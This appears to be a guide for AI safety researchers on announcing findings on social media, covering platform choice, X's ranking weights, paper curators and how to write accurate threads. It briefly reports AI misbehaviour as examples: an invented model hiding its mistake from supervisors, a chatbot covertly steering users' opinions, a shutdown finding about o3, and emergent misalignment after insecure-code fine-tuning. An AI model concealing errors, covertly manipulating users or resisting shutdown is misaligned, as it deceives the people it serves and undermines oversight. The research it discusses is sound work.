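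Lists like these sort people by their employer or subject, so a researcher who publishes evidence that AI models are dangerous can end up on the same list as someone who sells them. Several AI practitioners told Yan or wrote publicly that they were reluctant to keep using Bluesky, though Yan planned to use both platforms. Nobody seems to have measured how many people left, how many still subscribe to the lists, or whether the hostility has lasted.

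### What to weigh up

The choice of platform depends first on who needs to see the finding. A paper about a flaw in a company's monitoring system is mainly useful to engineers at that company and its competitors, who are most likely to see it on X. A paper on how people come to trust chatbots also needs readers in psychology, sociology and law. Quelle's figures suggest that more of those readers have Bluesky accounts, and Bluesky users can also find papers through *Paper Skygest* (2026), a personalised feed of academic work.

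Replies may be better on Bluesky, but the evidence is limited. Chemistry World reports a study of 2.6 million Bluesky posts about scholarly articles from January 2023 to July 2025. Almost half of the posts had at least ten likes and 11% had at least ten replies, which the researchers considered higher engagement than on X. Users also tended to summarise or comment on a paper instead of copying its title. However, a quarter of the posts were about medicine, and the reply counts don't distinguish friendly comments from those that point out errors.

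*Differences in disciplinary concentration and linguistic complexity between scientific posts* (Atanasov, 2026) compared posts on X and Bluesky that contained the word "science". A classifier labelled 16.6% of the Bluesky posts and 12.7% of the X posts as academic, and the Bluesky posts were slightly harder to read. Atanasov interprets this as a sign that scientists talk more to each other on Bluesky and more to the public on X. The differences are small, and many posts containing the word "science" have nothing to do with a new paper.

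Researchers risk harassment on both X and Bluesky. *The Great Pullback* (Watchorn and Schnelle, 2025) describes a survey of nearly 1,800 scholars, 49% of whom said that X and Facebook had become too hostile for meaningful academic exchange. Shiffman and Wester mention that harassment on X has particularly affected academics who are not white men. On Bluesky, working in AI can be enough to attract abuse. Which platform is worse therefore depends on the researcher, and a senior author can't assume that a junior colleague will be treated the same way.

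Some people refuse to use X because of its owner. In Shiffman and Wester's survey, 30% of respondents volunteered a dislike of Elon Musk as a reason for trying Bluesky. AI safety researchers have another reason for concern, because X belongs to Musk's AI company, xAI, which develops the Grok models. Anyone who posts a damaging result about Grok on X is therefore using a platform that Grok's developer controls. Co-authors and employers may also object to X. More than half of UK universities no longer actively use it, according to research by Andy Tattersall cited in Times Higher Education's *Has Academic Twitter found its voice again?* (2026), so an author at one of them may get no help there from the university's press office.

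X has also become harder to read without an account. In August 2026 it sent legal demands to Nitter and XCancel, which showed X posts to people who weren't logged in, and both went offline (The Next Web, *Nitter is offline after seven years, shut down by cease-and-desist letters*). Bluesky posts remain readable through many independent apps and websites (Techdirt, *X Kills Nitter And Xcancel, The Last Ways To Read Tweets*, 2026). A thread on X is therefore a poor way to reach an official or a reporter who may not have an account. A public web page with the same summary, including the experiment's conditions, solves this whatever platform the author prefers.

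Copying a finished thread to a second platform takes a few minutes. Answering replies takes much longer, though an account with no followers will get few. Someone joining Bluesky should start by finding the people they already follow on X. Quelle and colleagues found that academics who followed 10 percentage points more of their available Twitter contacts on the first day went on to post 9.6% more and were active on 12.6% more days. This may be because keen users do more of everything, but looking people up takes little time.

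For most technical safety findings, a reasonable plan is to post on X, copy the thread to Bluesky, and answer serious questions on both for the first few days. A researcher with time for only one platform should usually choose X, unless the intended readers are elsewhere or using X would mean putting up with abuse.

### LinkedIn, Threads and Mastodon

LinkedIn is the most useful of the other platforms. It was the leading platform for work-related activity in Watchorn and Schnelle's survey. *From Hub to Hustle* (Hansen and Estelle-Powers, 2026) reports that it also came first in a 2026 survey of people in scholarly publishing, 64% of whom used it at least three times a week. Users find it effective but formal, with little of the casual discussion that Twitter used to have. It could suit a finding meant for company managers or policy staff. The author should post the finding from a personal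 profile, because Hansen and Estelle-Powers report that LinkedIn gives personal profiles about 65% of the feed and company pages about 5%.

Meta's Threads had 141.5 million daily mobile users in January 2026, more than X. Few of them seem to use it for research. In the publishing survey, 85% of respondents did not use Threads.

Mastodon was the first place many academics tried after Musk bought Twitter. *Straddling Two Platforms* (Peña-Fernández, Larrondo-Ureta and Morales-i-Gras, 2025) studied 19,000 users who supported the move and found that very active academics, scientists and journalists had led it. Because Mastodon is split across servers, these groups struggled to rebuild the communities they had on Twitter. *The Failed Migration of Academic Twitter* followed a group of early adopters for a year. They were well connected to each other, but most became less active or went back to Twitter,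 and those with a large Twitter presence were more likely to drop out.

People on Mastodon servers devoted to a particular topic were more likely to stay, but many accounts even on those servers are now silent. *AI and Mathematical Work on Mastodon* (2026) identified 1,002 accounts of mathematics researchers and students, 690 of them on a server for mathematicians. It found no public posts from 730 of the accounts between January and September 2026. The other 272 had written nearly 25,000 posts, so an author whose readers include some of those people may still find posting there worthwhile.

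### When critics and authors read different platforms

Splitting a discussion between platforms makes criticism easier to miss. Take the invented experiment in which a model left a mistake out of its report in 12 of 100 runs. The author posts the result on X, where other safety researchers discuss whether a newer model would do the same. On Bluesky, a psychologist shares a screenshot and objects that the word "hide" implies an intention, which the experiment did not test for. The psychologist's followers agree, but the author never sees the objection. Each group may think the matter is settled.

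An author might give a good answer to an objection posted on another platform, or might change the wording in response, but only if someone passes the objection on. Blocklists make this worse, because an author may be unable to reply to a critic even after finding the post.

Scholars disagree about how much they lose by leaving X. Tanya de Grunwald, a podcast host quoted by Times Higher Education, argues that organisations that left are missing criticism they need to hear. Josh Shepperd, a media scholar, says in the same article that Bluesky is more supportive than Academic Twitter was but resembles a bubble where academics talk without outside scrutiny. Áine Mahon, who studies education, doubts that X is any better for scholarly judgement. Mahon argues that people defend their reputations instead of reconsidering their views when colleagues, journalists and trolls meet in one feed.

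The dataset dispute suggests that arguments spread between platforms, often in their most provocative form. Many people used both X and Bluesky, and the dispute soon reached X, where some users used it as a chance to troll. The technical question of how to collect public posts responsibly got much less attention than the outrage and the increasingly large datasets.

Separate communities can also be useful if their criticism reaches the author, because a group that has not heard the prevailing view on X may notice an assumption that everyone there shares. The simplest way to find this criticism is to search the other platforms for the paper's title and link a few days after the announcement, and again after any press coverage. Critics often leave out the link, so it helps to search for the main claim as well. The author can also put a contact address on the paper's web page and post any correction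 wherever the original claim appeared, including platforms where somebody else posted it.

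## How feeds, curating accounts and daily paper lists decide what is seen

Even on the right platform, a finding may not reach the right people. X's main feed, For You, selects a few dozen posts at a time for each user, many from accounts the user does not follow. A handful of people and websites also pick out new papers for everyone else, mostly within days of release, before other researchers have had time to repeat the experiments.

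### How a post gets into the feed

In 2023, Twitter explained in a blog post how it built this feed. Each time a user opened it, the system went through four steps:

1. It gathered about 1,500 posts, on average half from accounts the user followed and half from strangers.
2. For each post, a model estimated the chance that this user would react in each of ten ways, such as liking it or replying to it.
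3. The system multiplied each chance by a weight and added up the results to get the post's score.
4. It sorted the posts by score, applied filters to keep the feed varied, and mixed in advertisements.

Other people's reactions helped a stranger's post get through the first step. Twitter looked at what a user's contacts had engaged with and sorted users into about 145,000 communities. The more members of a community liked a post, the more closely the system associated it with that community. If safety researchers were the first to like a post about a paper, the system would mostly have offered it to similar users.

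Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, considered the weights in Twitter's engagement formula the most important thing the company revealed. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, he wrote that no major platform had published such a formula before. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works* lists a weight of 0.5 for a like and 13.5 for a reply. Tweet Hunter's *Understanding the X Algorithm* lists 75 for a reply that the post's author then engages with, −74 for a negative reaction such as muting the author, and −369 for a report. The weights soon changed. Messing's early reading, *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, lists 27 for a reply, twice the later figure.

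In the invented experiment, a model left a mistake out of its report in 12 of 100 runs. A careful post gives that figure and mentions that the model was told to finish the task whatever it takes. An alarming post says only "AI agents hide their mistakes from their supervisors". The table shows both posts' scores for one user, calculated with invented probabilities and four of the 2023 weights.

| Predicted reaction | Weight | Careful post: chance | Careful post: points | Alarming post: chance | Alarming post: points |
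|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 0.050 | 4% | 0.020 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 0.2% | 0.027 | 2% | 0.270 |
| Reply the author engages with | 75 | 0.1% | 0.075 | 0.5% | 0.375 |
| Negative reaction | −74 | 0.05% | −0.037 | 0.2% | −0.148 |
| Total | | | 0.115 | | 0.517 |

The user is more than twice as likely to like the careful post, but the alarming one scores 4.5 times as high because it is more likely to start an argument. The formula gives a reply the same weight whether it is a correction, a compliment or an insult.

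How much a higher score increases a post's reach depends on which other posts are competing and how users respond, so a score 4.5 times as high does not bring 4.5 times as many readers. Narayanan makes this point about paying subscribers, whose scores Twitter multiplied by two to four. Only the company could measure the effect on reach.

### What X published in 2026

X released code for a new post-ranking system on 20 January 2026, and Elon Musk promised an update every four weeks, according to PPC Land (2026). The ranking model is based on Grok, according to xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026). The code was of limited use to outsiders. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, called it "redacted" in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), and the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* noted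 that the weights appeared to be missing. A second release in May included a version that programmers could run but still left out the weights.

Antipov (2026) reports in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* that X added the working weights on 13 August. *X published the real rules of reach*, by the digital agency Foreground Digital (2026), lists the main weights, and its figures match those in Social Media Today.

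| Predicted reaction | 2023 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the link to the post | Not listed | 20 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Reply the author engages with | 75 | Not listed |
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Opening a link in the post | Not listed | 0.2 |
| Choosing "not interested" | Part of −74 | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | Part of −74 | −58.8 |
| Blocking the author | Part of −74 | −31.2 |
| Reporting the post | −369 | −234 |

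A reply is now worth ten likes instead of 27. If the negative reaction in the invented example is choosing "not interested", the careful post scores 0.038 with the new weights and the alarming one 0.034. But if the chance of the user choosing "not interested" in the alarming post were 0.1% instead of 0.2%, that post would score 0.077, about twice as much as the careful one. Alarming posts can still score higher, but they now depend more on not annoying the reader.

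The large weight for copying a post's link could help useful papers, because people copy links to send to colleagues. A 0.3% chance that a reader copies the link would add 0.06 to the careful post's score, more than its likes add. People also copy links to posts they want to mock, and those copies get the same weight.

JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the August code that its author prepared with the help of AI, describes several further rules that affect research threads:

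- The system multiplies the scores of strangers' posts by 0.75. It does the same to replies and reposts from accounts the user follows, so a colleague's repost starts at a disadvantage to an original post.
- When two people follow each other, the reply weight for their original posts rises from 5 to 20.
- If several posts from one conversation qualify for the feed, only the highest-scoring one stays. A user may therefore see the opening claim of a thread without the post that qualifies it.
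- If an author has fewer than 1,000 followers and a post has fewer than 1,000 impressions, the post can compete for a boost to around the 15th or 16th place in the feed. Only one post at a time gets it.
- Posts recommended to strangers have to pass 26 checks that do not apply when the user follows the author. The filters deliberately catch too much spam rather than too little, so they sometimes remove legitimate posts.

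The last rule could affect summaries of findings about weapons or self-harm, because an accurate summary may resemble the posts that filters are meant to remove. Nobody seems to have tested whether it does.

The published weights may already be out of date. On 20 October, Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* reported two changes meant to make the feed rely less on likes, reposts and replies. Outsiders also cannot confirm that the live system matches the public code unless X lets them check. Musk promised in July to let outside reviewers do so, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026).

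### Links and other disputed rules

Many researchers believe that X hides posts that link to other websites, which would be a serious problem for anyone announcing a paper, but the evidence is mixed. Social Media Today lists links among the things X penalises. PostEverywhere, which sells a post-scheduling tool, cites data from its competitor Buffer showing that link posts by accounts without a paid subscription have had a median engagement of zero since March 2025, meaning that at least half of them got no reaction.

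However, the August weights that Foreground Digital lists include no penalty for links, and opening one counts slightly in a post's favour. Link posts could do badly even without a penalty, because someone who leaves to read a paper is not replying or reposting, so the model may predict fewer reactions to such posts. Many link posts also come from small accounts that publish automatically and would get little response anyway. The poor results are reasonably well documented, at least for free accounts, but these explanations are guesses.

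Authors often respond by moving the link into a reply, but a user who sees only the first post then has no link to open.

JOPR explains that the weight for reports applies to the predicted chance that a particular user will report a post, not to the number of reports already made. Reports are rare, so they need a large weight to have any influence. Another popular claim, that one report cancels 468 likes, is therefore wrong. It comes from dividing the weight for reports, 234, by the weight for likes, 0.5. Coordinated reporting could still affect a post through moderation or through the data X uses to train its model.

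Some people who run accounts about AI safety also suspect that X limits the reach of threads drafted with a chatbot. None of the listed weights concerns AI-written text. A spam filter could have that effect, but a fall in views doesn't show that one did, because views fall for many reasons. According to Slashdot, a new "Under the Hood" page in X's app settings lets eligible users see whether ranking systems have affected their account or posts.

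### A feed of papers from people the user follows

Bluesky lets anyone build a feed and offer it to other users. Sophie Greenwood and Nikhil Garg of Cornell Tech used this to make *Paper Skygest*, which shows posts about research by accounts the user follows, newest first. It includes posts that link to a journal or preprint site or contain at least three keywords typical of paper announcements. The feed does not rank posts by predicted reactions, so alarming posts get no advantage over dull ones.

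Greenwood and Garg launched the feed in March 2025. Over the next six months, an average of 1,029 people used it each day. About half the users hardly came back after the first week, but the rest were still using it almost as much four months later. In the week after people first tried it, they liked an average of 0.56 more posts about papers than in the week before, and the share of their likes that went to such posts rose by 3.5 percentage points. There was no randomised control group, and some people may have tried the feed because they were already becoming more interested in research.

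Such a feed depends entirely on whom the user follows, so a paper by an unknown group appears only if one of those accounts posts about it. At the time of the study, the feed left out plain reposts, although Greenwood and Garg were testing a version that included them. MySky, another Bluesky feed, lets users inspect and change how it ranks posts. *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026) introduced it in September.

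### Curating accounts and daily lists

Unlike Skygest, which works automatically, AK and Aran Komatsuzaki pick papers by hand, each using their own judgement of what is interesting. Neither has published criteria or a way for authors to appeal. Their selections probably bring papers some extra citations. A curator with a large following can show an unknown group's paper to more researchers than the group could reach in years of posting.

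Hugging Face launched Daily Papers in May 2023 as a page of papers picked by AK, who worked there at the time. Users now vote for recent arXiv papers, and those with the most votes appear at the top. Authors should check the current rules on who can submit a paper before release day, because a late submission may miss early readers.

*Paper Espresso* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 13,388 papers that appeared on the list between May 2023 and April 2026. The list covers about 2–3% of arXiv, but arXiv includes physics, mathematics and other fields that Daily Papers mostly leaves out. Guandalino and colleagues' count works out to about 7,900 AI preprints a month. In October 2025, its busiest month, Daily Papers included 923 papers, roughly 12% of that figure. The true share was probably lower, since the number of AI preprints has been growing.

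Half of the papers on the list received 13 votes or fewer, while the top tenth received at least 52 and the most popular had 664. This gap shows only that attention is concentrated. Du and colleagues take it as evidence that votes separate high-impact work from the rest, but the same pattern could appear if voters noticed whatever was already at the top.

Safety papers compete there with every other kind of AI research. The five most common topics, which include image generation and reinforcement learning, make up 56% of the papers, and none of them is a safety topic.

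The available lists have also changed. Papers with Code, a site owned by Meta that linked papers to their software, closed in July 2025, and Hugging Face launched a page of trending papers to replace it. On alphaXiv, readers can browse arXiv papers in a more convenient format and comment on them. Digg's AI news site follows people it picked for their connections on X, which gives those people another way to influence which papers others hear about.

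### How early attention grows

People pay more attention to whatever comes first. Skygest users were four times as likely to like a post at the top of their feed as one that never rose above fifth place, even though the feed sorts posts by time rather than quality. But some users may have opened the feed just after a friend posted, which would make the effect look larger than it is.

Greenwood and Garg also describe a study of the National Bureau of Economic Research's email announcing new working papers. The order of the papers is effectively random, but those listed first got 33% more views and 27% more citations. This is some of the best evidence that a lucky position can affect a paper's later influence, although it comes from an economics email rather than a social media feed.

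A list sorted by votes can turn a small early lead into a large one. Suppose two equally good papers have three votes and two votes after an hour, which puts the first at the top and the second in fifth place. If 4% of the next 1,000 visitors vote for the top paper and 1% vote for the other, the totals become 43 and 12. Later visitors may assume from these totals that the top paper is much better. An author whose colleagues all vote in the first hour can get the same benefit.

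X's ranking formula does not directly count likes, so the process is less certain there. Early reactions can still help a post by adding to the data the model learns from, and reposts show it to more people. Curators watch the same feeds, so a post that starts well is also more likely to reach them.

### Votes and views as signals for other tools

Paper Espresso takes its papers only from Hugging Face's Daily Papers, summarises each one with a language model, and ranks them by votes. It then reports which research topics are rising or falling. These trends describe what Hugging Face users like, and someone planning a research budget could easily mistake them for trends in the whole field.

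*DeepXiv-SDK* (Qian, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a service that helps AI agents search arXiv. For each paper, it can supply citation counts and the numbers of views, likes and reposts on X. Agents can choose to use these numbers when deciding which papers to examine further.

One burst of attention can be counted several times. A curator shares a paper after reading the abstract, the curator's followers vote for it on Hugging Face, Paper Espresso includes it in a trend report, and an AI agent shortlists it because a post about it got many views on X. Someone who finds the paper in all four places may think that four sources independently judged it important, even if nobody checked the experiment. People who look at a post because it is wrong also add to its views, so a high count can reflect ridicule as well as admiration.

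### Nobody can read everything

Curators have a good answer to much of this criticism. With 260 new AI preprints a day, reading each for ten minutes would take 43 hours, so somebody or something has to choose. Without curators, most people would rely more on famous names and personal contacts, which are no fairer to newcomers. Raw lists are not much help either. About 96% of the Bluesky posts linking to arXiv came from automated accounts, many of which post every new paper in a category. A named curator at least has recognisable tastes, and readers can follow several curators whose tastes differ.

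Software can now process every arXiv paper, because DeepXiv covers all of arXiv and usually adds new papers within 24 hours. Du and colleagues say that processing every paper is neither feasible nor necessary, since most researchers need only the high-impact ones. But selecting those would require somebody to recognise them on the day they come out, when votes mostly measure how interesting a paper looks.

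A safety researcher can follow curators to keep up with the field and use software to avoid missing papers on their own subject. For example, someone who works on detecting deception in language models could have an AI agent search every new paper on that subject each week, with social media counts switched off so that it also finds relevant papers nobody has shared.

### Small groups and null results

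X's rules help small groups a little. Their posts may get the boost for authors with fewer than 1,000 followers, and a strong post can overcome the 25% penalty on posts from accounts the reader doesn't follow. But well-known researchers have more followers, and those who follow each other benefit from the higher reply weight. A small group will usually do better by sending the paper directly to ten people who work on the same problem than by writing a more exciting post.

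People are less likely to argue about a null result, in which an experiment finds no effect, or to send it to a friend or vote for it. A system that ranks papers by those reactions will therefore tend to show it to fewer people, even when it matters. Suppose another team repeats the invented office test on a newer model, which leaves the mistake out in 1 of 100 runs whether or not the instructions say "finish the task whatever it takes". Anyone worried about the original finding should want to know this. No study appears to have measured how much less widely null results are seen in AI safety.

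The Daily Papers data suggest that replications may also get fewer votes because they lack novelty. Papers with unusual combinations of topics got twice as many votes as those with conventional ones, and a replication normally has the same topics as the original. Timing could also hurt replications, since a careful one can take several months, and Du and colleagues found that the typical topic lost half of its share of the list within a month of its peak. That figure probably exaggerates how quickly interest fades, because many topics had few papers and a single busy month could create a peak by chance.

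If alarming results spread and null results do not, people who learn about AI safety from their feeds will think that models misbehave more often, and in more situations, than the experiments show. The same bias can benefit companies when the exciting news that a new safety method works spreads further than a null result showing that it fails on another model.

Researchers who publish a null result should contact the people who cited or shared the original finding rather than wait for the feed to reach them. These people most need the result, and many of them are easy to identify. The researchers can ask the original team to link to the new paper from their thread, and can tell the curators and newsletter writers who covered the first result. The new paper's title should name the original finding, so that anyone who searches for it also finds the failed replication.

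## Writing the thread so that the conditions survive

Many people will see only the first post of a thread, because reposts, screenshots and X's feed often separate it from the rest. Authors can't control this, so they have to make the first post accurate on its own.

### What changes between a paper and a post

*Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings* (Wührl, Wright and colleagues, 2024) compared 800 findings from papers in medicine, psychology, biology and computer science with sentences that reported them on Twitter or in the news. Annotators with a degree in the same or a related field judged how the meaning had changed. In one example, a finding about fathers and adolescents became a claim about parents and kids.

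| Change from the paper | Tweets | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| More general | 67.4% | 42.5% |
| More sensational | 50.6% | 39.6% |
| More certain | 32.9% | 33.0% |
| Stronger claim about cause | 12.4% | 14.2% |

Tweets were much more likely than news articles to leave out the limits on whom or what a finding covered, but no more likely to overstate how certain it was. Computer science had the highest share of reports that overstated the paper's certainty, at 43.5% across tweets and news.

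The percentages are probably too high for tweets in general, because the researchers left out reports that nearly copied the paper's wording. The annotators also often disagreed. Their agreement on generality was 0.20, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The study did not separate authors' own tweets from other people's.

Some of the exaggeration starts with authors. In 2012, *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage* examined 41 medical trials for spin, meaning wording that makes a treatment look better than the results justify. Of the 17 trials with spin in the abstract, 16 had press releases and news stories with the same spin. Of the 24 trials without spin in the abstract, three had spin in the press release. *Causal language and strength of inference in academic and media articles* looked at 50 of the health studies people shared most on social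 media in 2015. Reviewers considered the causal language too strong for the evidence in 34% of the papers and in 48% of the media articles about them.

Where a qualification appears may matter too. *Modeling Information Change in Science Communication with Semantically Matched Paraphrases* (2022) found that journalists tended to tone down findings from abstracts but overstate those from limitations sections. This may be because scientists write more cautiously in limitations sections, so there is more caution for journalists to leave out. Nobody seems to have done a similar study of AI safety threads.

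### Whether to wait for the paper

Authors should usually wait until the paper is public before posting the thread, so that readers can check the thread against the paper. Writing the paper also shows which experiments are missing, which is one reason Ethan Perez of Anthropic allows two to four weeks or more for it in *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* (2024). A thread posted before the paper is written may announce a result that the missing experiments would have changed.

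Some findings can't wait for a paper, because people may be using a model with a dangerous flaw. Even then, the developer usually needs to hear about the flaw before the public does. Posting a thread first can also bring useful criticism while the researchers still have time to act on it. Palisade Research, a non-profit, released its May 2025 finding about OpenAI's o3 model and shutdown this way.

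Fear of losing credit to another team is a weaker reason to hurry. Perez tells junior researchers that others have almost never really done the same work, because very few people in alignment work on the same problem. An author who can't wait can publish a two-page note with the prompts, the number of runs and the comparison condition. The first post should then say that the full paper is not out yet.

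### Posting while a paper is under review

Many machine learning conferences use anonymous review, in which reviewers are not supposed to know who wrote a paper. A reviewer who has seen the thread knows who wrote it, which may help famous authors at the expense of unknown ones. Conferences have dealt with this in different ways.

The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs major conferences on language technology, used to bar authors from posting preprints under their own names from a month before the submission deadline until the decision. Authors could leave up a preprint they had posted earlier, but the ACL asked them not to advertise it. The ACL abolished this anonymity period in January 2024.

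CVPR, a large computer vision conference, let authors post their 2022 submissions on arXiv during review but not promote them on social media. The reasoning was that a preprint mostly reaches people who look for it, whereas a popular thread can appear in a reviewer's feed even if they weren't looking for it.

In recent years, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR have all allowed authors to post preprints under their own names during review. In its calls for papers, ICML has strongly discouraged authors from advertising these preprints on social media or in the press, and has prohibited them from identifying the work as an ICML submission. ICLR makes submissions public without names, so anyone who sees a thread about one can easily work out who wrote it.

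Conference organisers can change their rules on anonymity and promotion every year. *Research Paper Release Checklist* (Carlini, 2022) lists checking the call for papers for anonymity rules as the first step for conference submissions. If the rules restrict promotion, the author can post the thread well before the deadline or wait until the decision. Waiting can take several months, and the model in the experiment may go out of date in that time. If the rules allow promotion, the thread should still not name the conference.

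### Picking the leading result

A paper may have a dozen results, but a first post has room for one or two. *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers*, by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, recommends building a paper around one to three claims. Carlini's *How to win a best paper award* (2026) allows only one idea. Nanda also suggests describing the work to someone and asking them to repeat it back, and listing the ways a reader might conclude too much from it. Both exercises work well on a draft post, because a colleague who has read only the post will often repeat back a broader claim than the author meant.

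A recent experiment on political persuasion shows how much depends on this choice. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built their own chatbot and recruited registered voters from three US states to use it. After four weeks, they randomly assigned 3,160 of these people to three groups for another eight weeks:

- For the covert group, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against each person's view on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever it could do so naturally.
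- The open group used an ordinary chatbot and then, at the end, had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.
- The control group used an ordinary chatbot throughout.

The researchers then treated support for a basic income of $1,500 a month as a vote in an imaginary referendum. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved the vote by 1 percentage point in the direction the chatbot had argued, and one open conversation moved it by 21. An author could start a thread with either result:

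> For eight weeks, people used a chatbot that quietly argued against their views on basic income. It moved opinion by about 1 percentage point.

> People had one conversation with a chatbot that argued against their views on basic income. It moved opinion by 21 percentage points.

Both posts are accurate, but someone who saw only the first might decide that worries about AI persuasion are overblown, and someone who saw only the second might think chatbots could easily swing an election.

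A thread could reasonably lead with the covert result, as the paper's title does, because that result is new. Earlier experiments had already shown that chatbots can persuade people who agree to a conversation about politics. The covert test is also closer to what people fear, a company quietly steering its users. But a reader who sees only that result may think chatbots are bad at persuading people, when the study found that they are very good at it once a conversation starts.

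The open result is larger and more certain, and it matters to anyone writing rules for campaign chatbots. But the researchers arranged that conversation as part of a paid study, and people rarely have such conversations in ordinary use. The contrast between the two results is the most informative finding, so the first post should include both numbers.

### Getting the comparison right

If a post gives both numbers, readers may divide one by the other, but "21 times as persuasive" would be wrong. The 95% confidence interval for the covert result, which is the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points. The true effect could be zero, in which case no ratio exists, or more than 3 points.

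The researchers' main measure was the average of people's answers to three questions about basic income. This average picks up smaller changes of opinion than a yes-or-no vote does. On that measure, the covert effect was 0.034 standard deviations and the open effect was 0.36, about ten times as large. (A standard deviation measures how much people's answers vary.) Velez and colleagues use this ratio themselves.

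Even on this measure, the covert effect was barely distinguishable from zero (one-sided p = 0.025). Nanda warns that central findings in social science papers usually fail to replicate when their p-values are between 0.01 and 0.05. That matters less here because the message is that the effect was small, and an effect of zero would also support it.

The researchers also measured the two effects at different times. They asked about the open conversation immediately after it ended, whereas most of the covert arguments were days or weeks old by the final survey. In a separate test, they paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot instructed to be positive about it, and the effect fell from 0.168 standard deviations to 0.101 in three weeks. The 21-point effect would probably shrink too, but the researchers did not follow these participants long enough to find out.

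### Choosing the figure

Many researchers judge a paper by its first figure. For work only loosely related to his own, Perez advises usually reading only the title, abstract and first figure. Nanda thinks an explanatory diagram should be good enough to catch people's eye as the first image in a thread.

An image also reaches people who never see its post, because others save it and put it in slides. Carlini argues that readers should be able to understand each figure without the text, and that a figure too complicated to explain in a caption should be split into several. On social media, the caption often gets lost, so the important conditions have to be inside the image.

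For the persuasion study, an author could post a chart from the paper that shows the covert and open effects with their confidence intervals, and add "after eight weeks" and "right after the chat" to the labels. This is a better choice than a screenshot of the chatbot, which would not show what happened to participants.

Safety researchers often have a screenshot of a model saying something alarming, which is more tempting to post than a chart. The screenshot gives a better sense of what the behaviour looks like, and one trustworthy example is enough to support a claim that the behaviour exists. But a screenshot can't show how often the behaviour happened, and readers tend to assume the example is typical. Nanda recommends saying how the researchers picked an example and adding some chosen at random. The author can also print the rate on the screenshot, such as "1 of 12 cases in 100 runs".

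### Stating the setup, the denominator and the main limit

Perez notes that one or two missing details about how someone ran an experiment often make its results impossible to interpret. He was writing about messages to a research supervisor, who can ask for the details, but people reading a feed rarely do.

In the invented office experiment, the missing details would be the instruction to "finish the task whatever it takes" and the result without that instruction. Readers also need to know what total a percentage is taken from. "The model hid its mistake 12% of the time" could mean 12 of 100 runs of one scenario or 12% of all the mistakes the model makes at work.

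The size of the effect in the persuasion study also depends on who is counted. The covert result is an average over everyone whose chatbot had the hidden instructions, but basic income never came up in conversation for 40% of them. A critic could reasonably object that the chatbot had no chance to persuade these people. Velez and colleagues therefore also estimated the effect on people the chatbot did argue with. It was 0.068 standard deviations, twice the overall figure but only about a fifth of the open effect.

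Then the author has to decide which limitation goes in the first post. The paper lists several, and they point in different directions. The instructions were deliberately restrained, and the researchers did not train the model to be more persuasive, so a determined company might do better. But the researchers chose a topic on which opinions should be easy to move, and after five of the eight weeks they added features to the platform to get more people talking about the economy. A useful test is to delete each limitation from the draft and ask whether a reader would now believe something false. The 40% and the timing of the measurements pass this test, because without them the comparison looks more even than it was. This version includes both:

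> For 8 weeks, a chatbot slipped arguments against users' views on basic income into ordinary chats. Opinion moved about 1 point, and the topic never came up for 40% of these users. One openly persuasive chat moved opinion 21 points, measured right after.

The post leaves room for a link within X's 280-character limit for accounts without a paid subscription. It is harder to read than either one-sided version and will probably spread less.

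Carlini advises authors not to hedge in an abstract and to state "the clean (but true) version" of the result, because everyone knows they have only a few sentences. This is good advice about vague hedges such as "may in some cases", which tell the reader nothing, but a condition like "measured right after" makes the claim more precise. Readers of an abstract also have the rest of the paper, but a reposted sentence may reach people without any context.

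### The rest of the thread

The later posts can be short, since only interested people will read them. For the persuasion study, they might cover:

1. **The participants.** They were registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. The researchers assigned them to groups at random and paid them to have at least ten conversations a week.
2. **Why the covert effect was small.** The chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations. The sentences that mentioned it came to a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation.
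3. **The remaining limits.** The study tested one topic and one set of restrained instructions, and participants knew that they were in a study.
4. **The side effects.** The covert group found the chatbot slightly more biased than the control group did and was less willing to keep using it.
5. **The sources.** This post has the paper, any code and data, the authors' names and who funded the work.

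The first post should also link to the paper. Putting the link in a reply might bring more views, but people who see only the first post couldn't check it against the paper.

Readers can use the code to answer questions that the authors did not think of. Nanda recommends checking that it runs on a fresh machine and adding a notebook that shows how to use the main parts. For many safety papers, the exact prompts and some complete transcripts are even more useful, because a critic's first question is usually what the researchers told the model to do. If some material could help people misuse models, such as a working method for getting around safeguards, the author can say in the thread what the team has withheld and how other researchers can ask for it.

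Naming the authors gives junior researchers credit and shows readers whom to ask. This matters most when a senior colleague with a large following posts the thread, because readers may otherwise attribute the work to that person. But being named can bring abuse, so the person posting should ask each co-author first. The spelling of the names is also worth checking, since Carlini once published a paper with his own name misspelled.

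### The announcement of emergent misalignment

One of the best-known threads in AI safety left out how often the behaviour it reported occurred. Jan Betley and colleagues released *Emergent Misalignment* in February 2025. They fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code. On eight questions that the researchers had selected, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, such as praising Nazis or recommending that humanity be enslaved. On a larger set of pre-registered questions, chosen before the test, the figure was about 6%.

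Researchers can legitimately select questions to show what an effect looks like, but the rate on those questions is weak evidence about other questions. The rate on the pre-registered set is a better guide to how widely the behaviour spreads. Neither figure is the model's overall rate of misalignment, which depends on what people ask.

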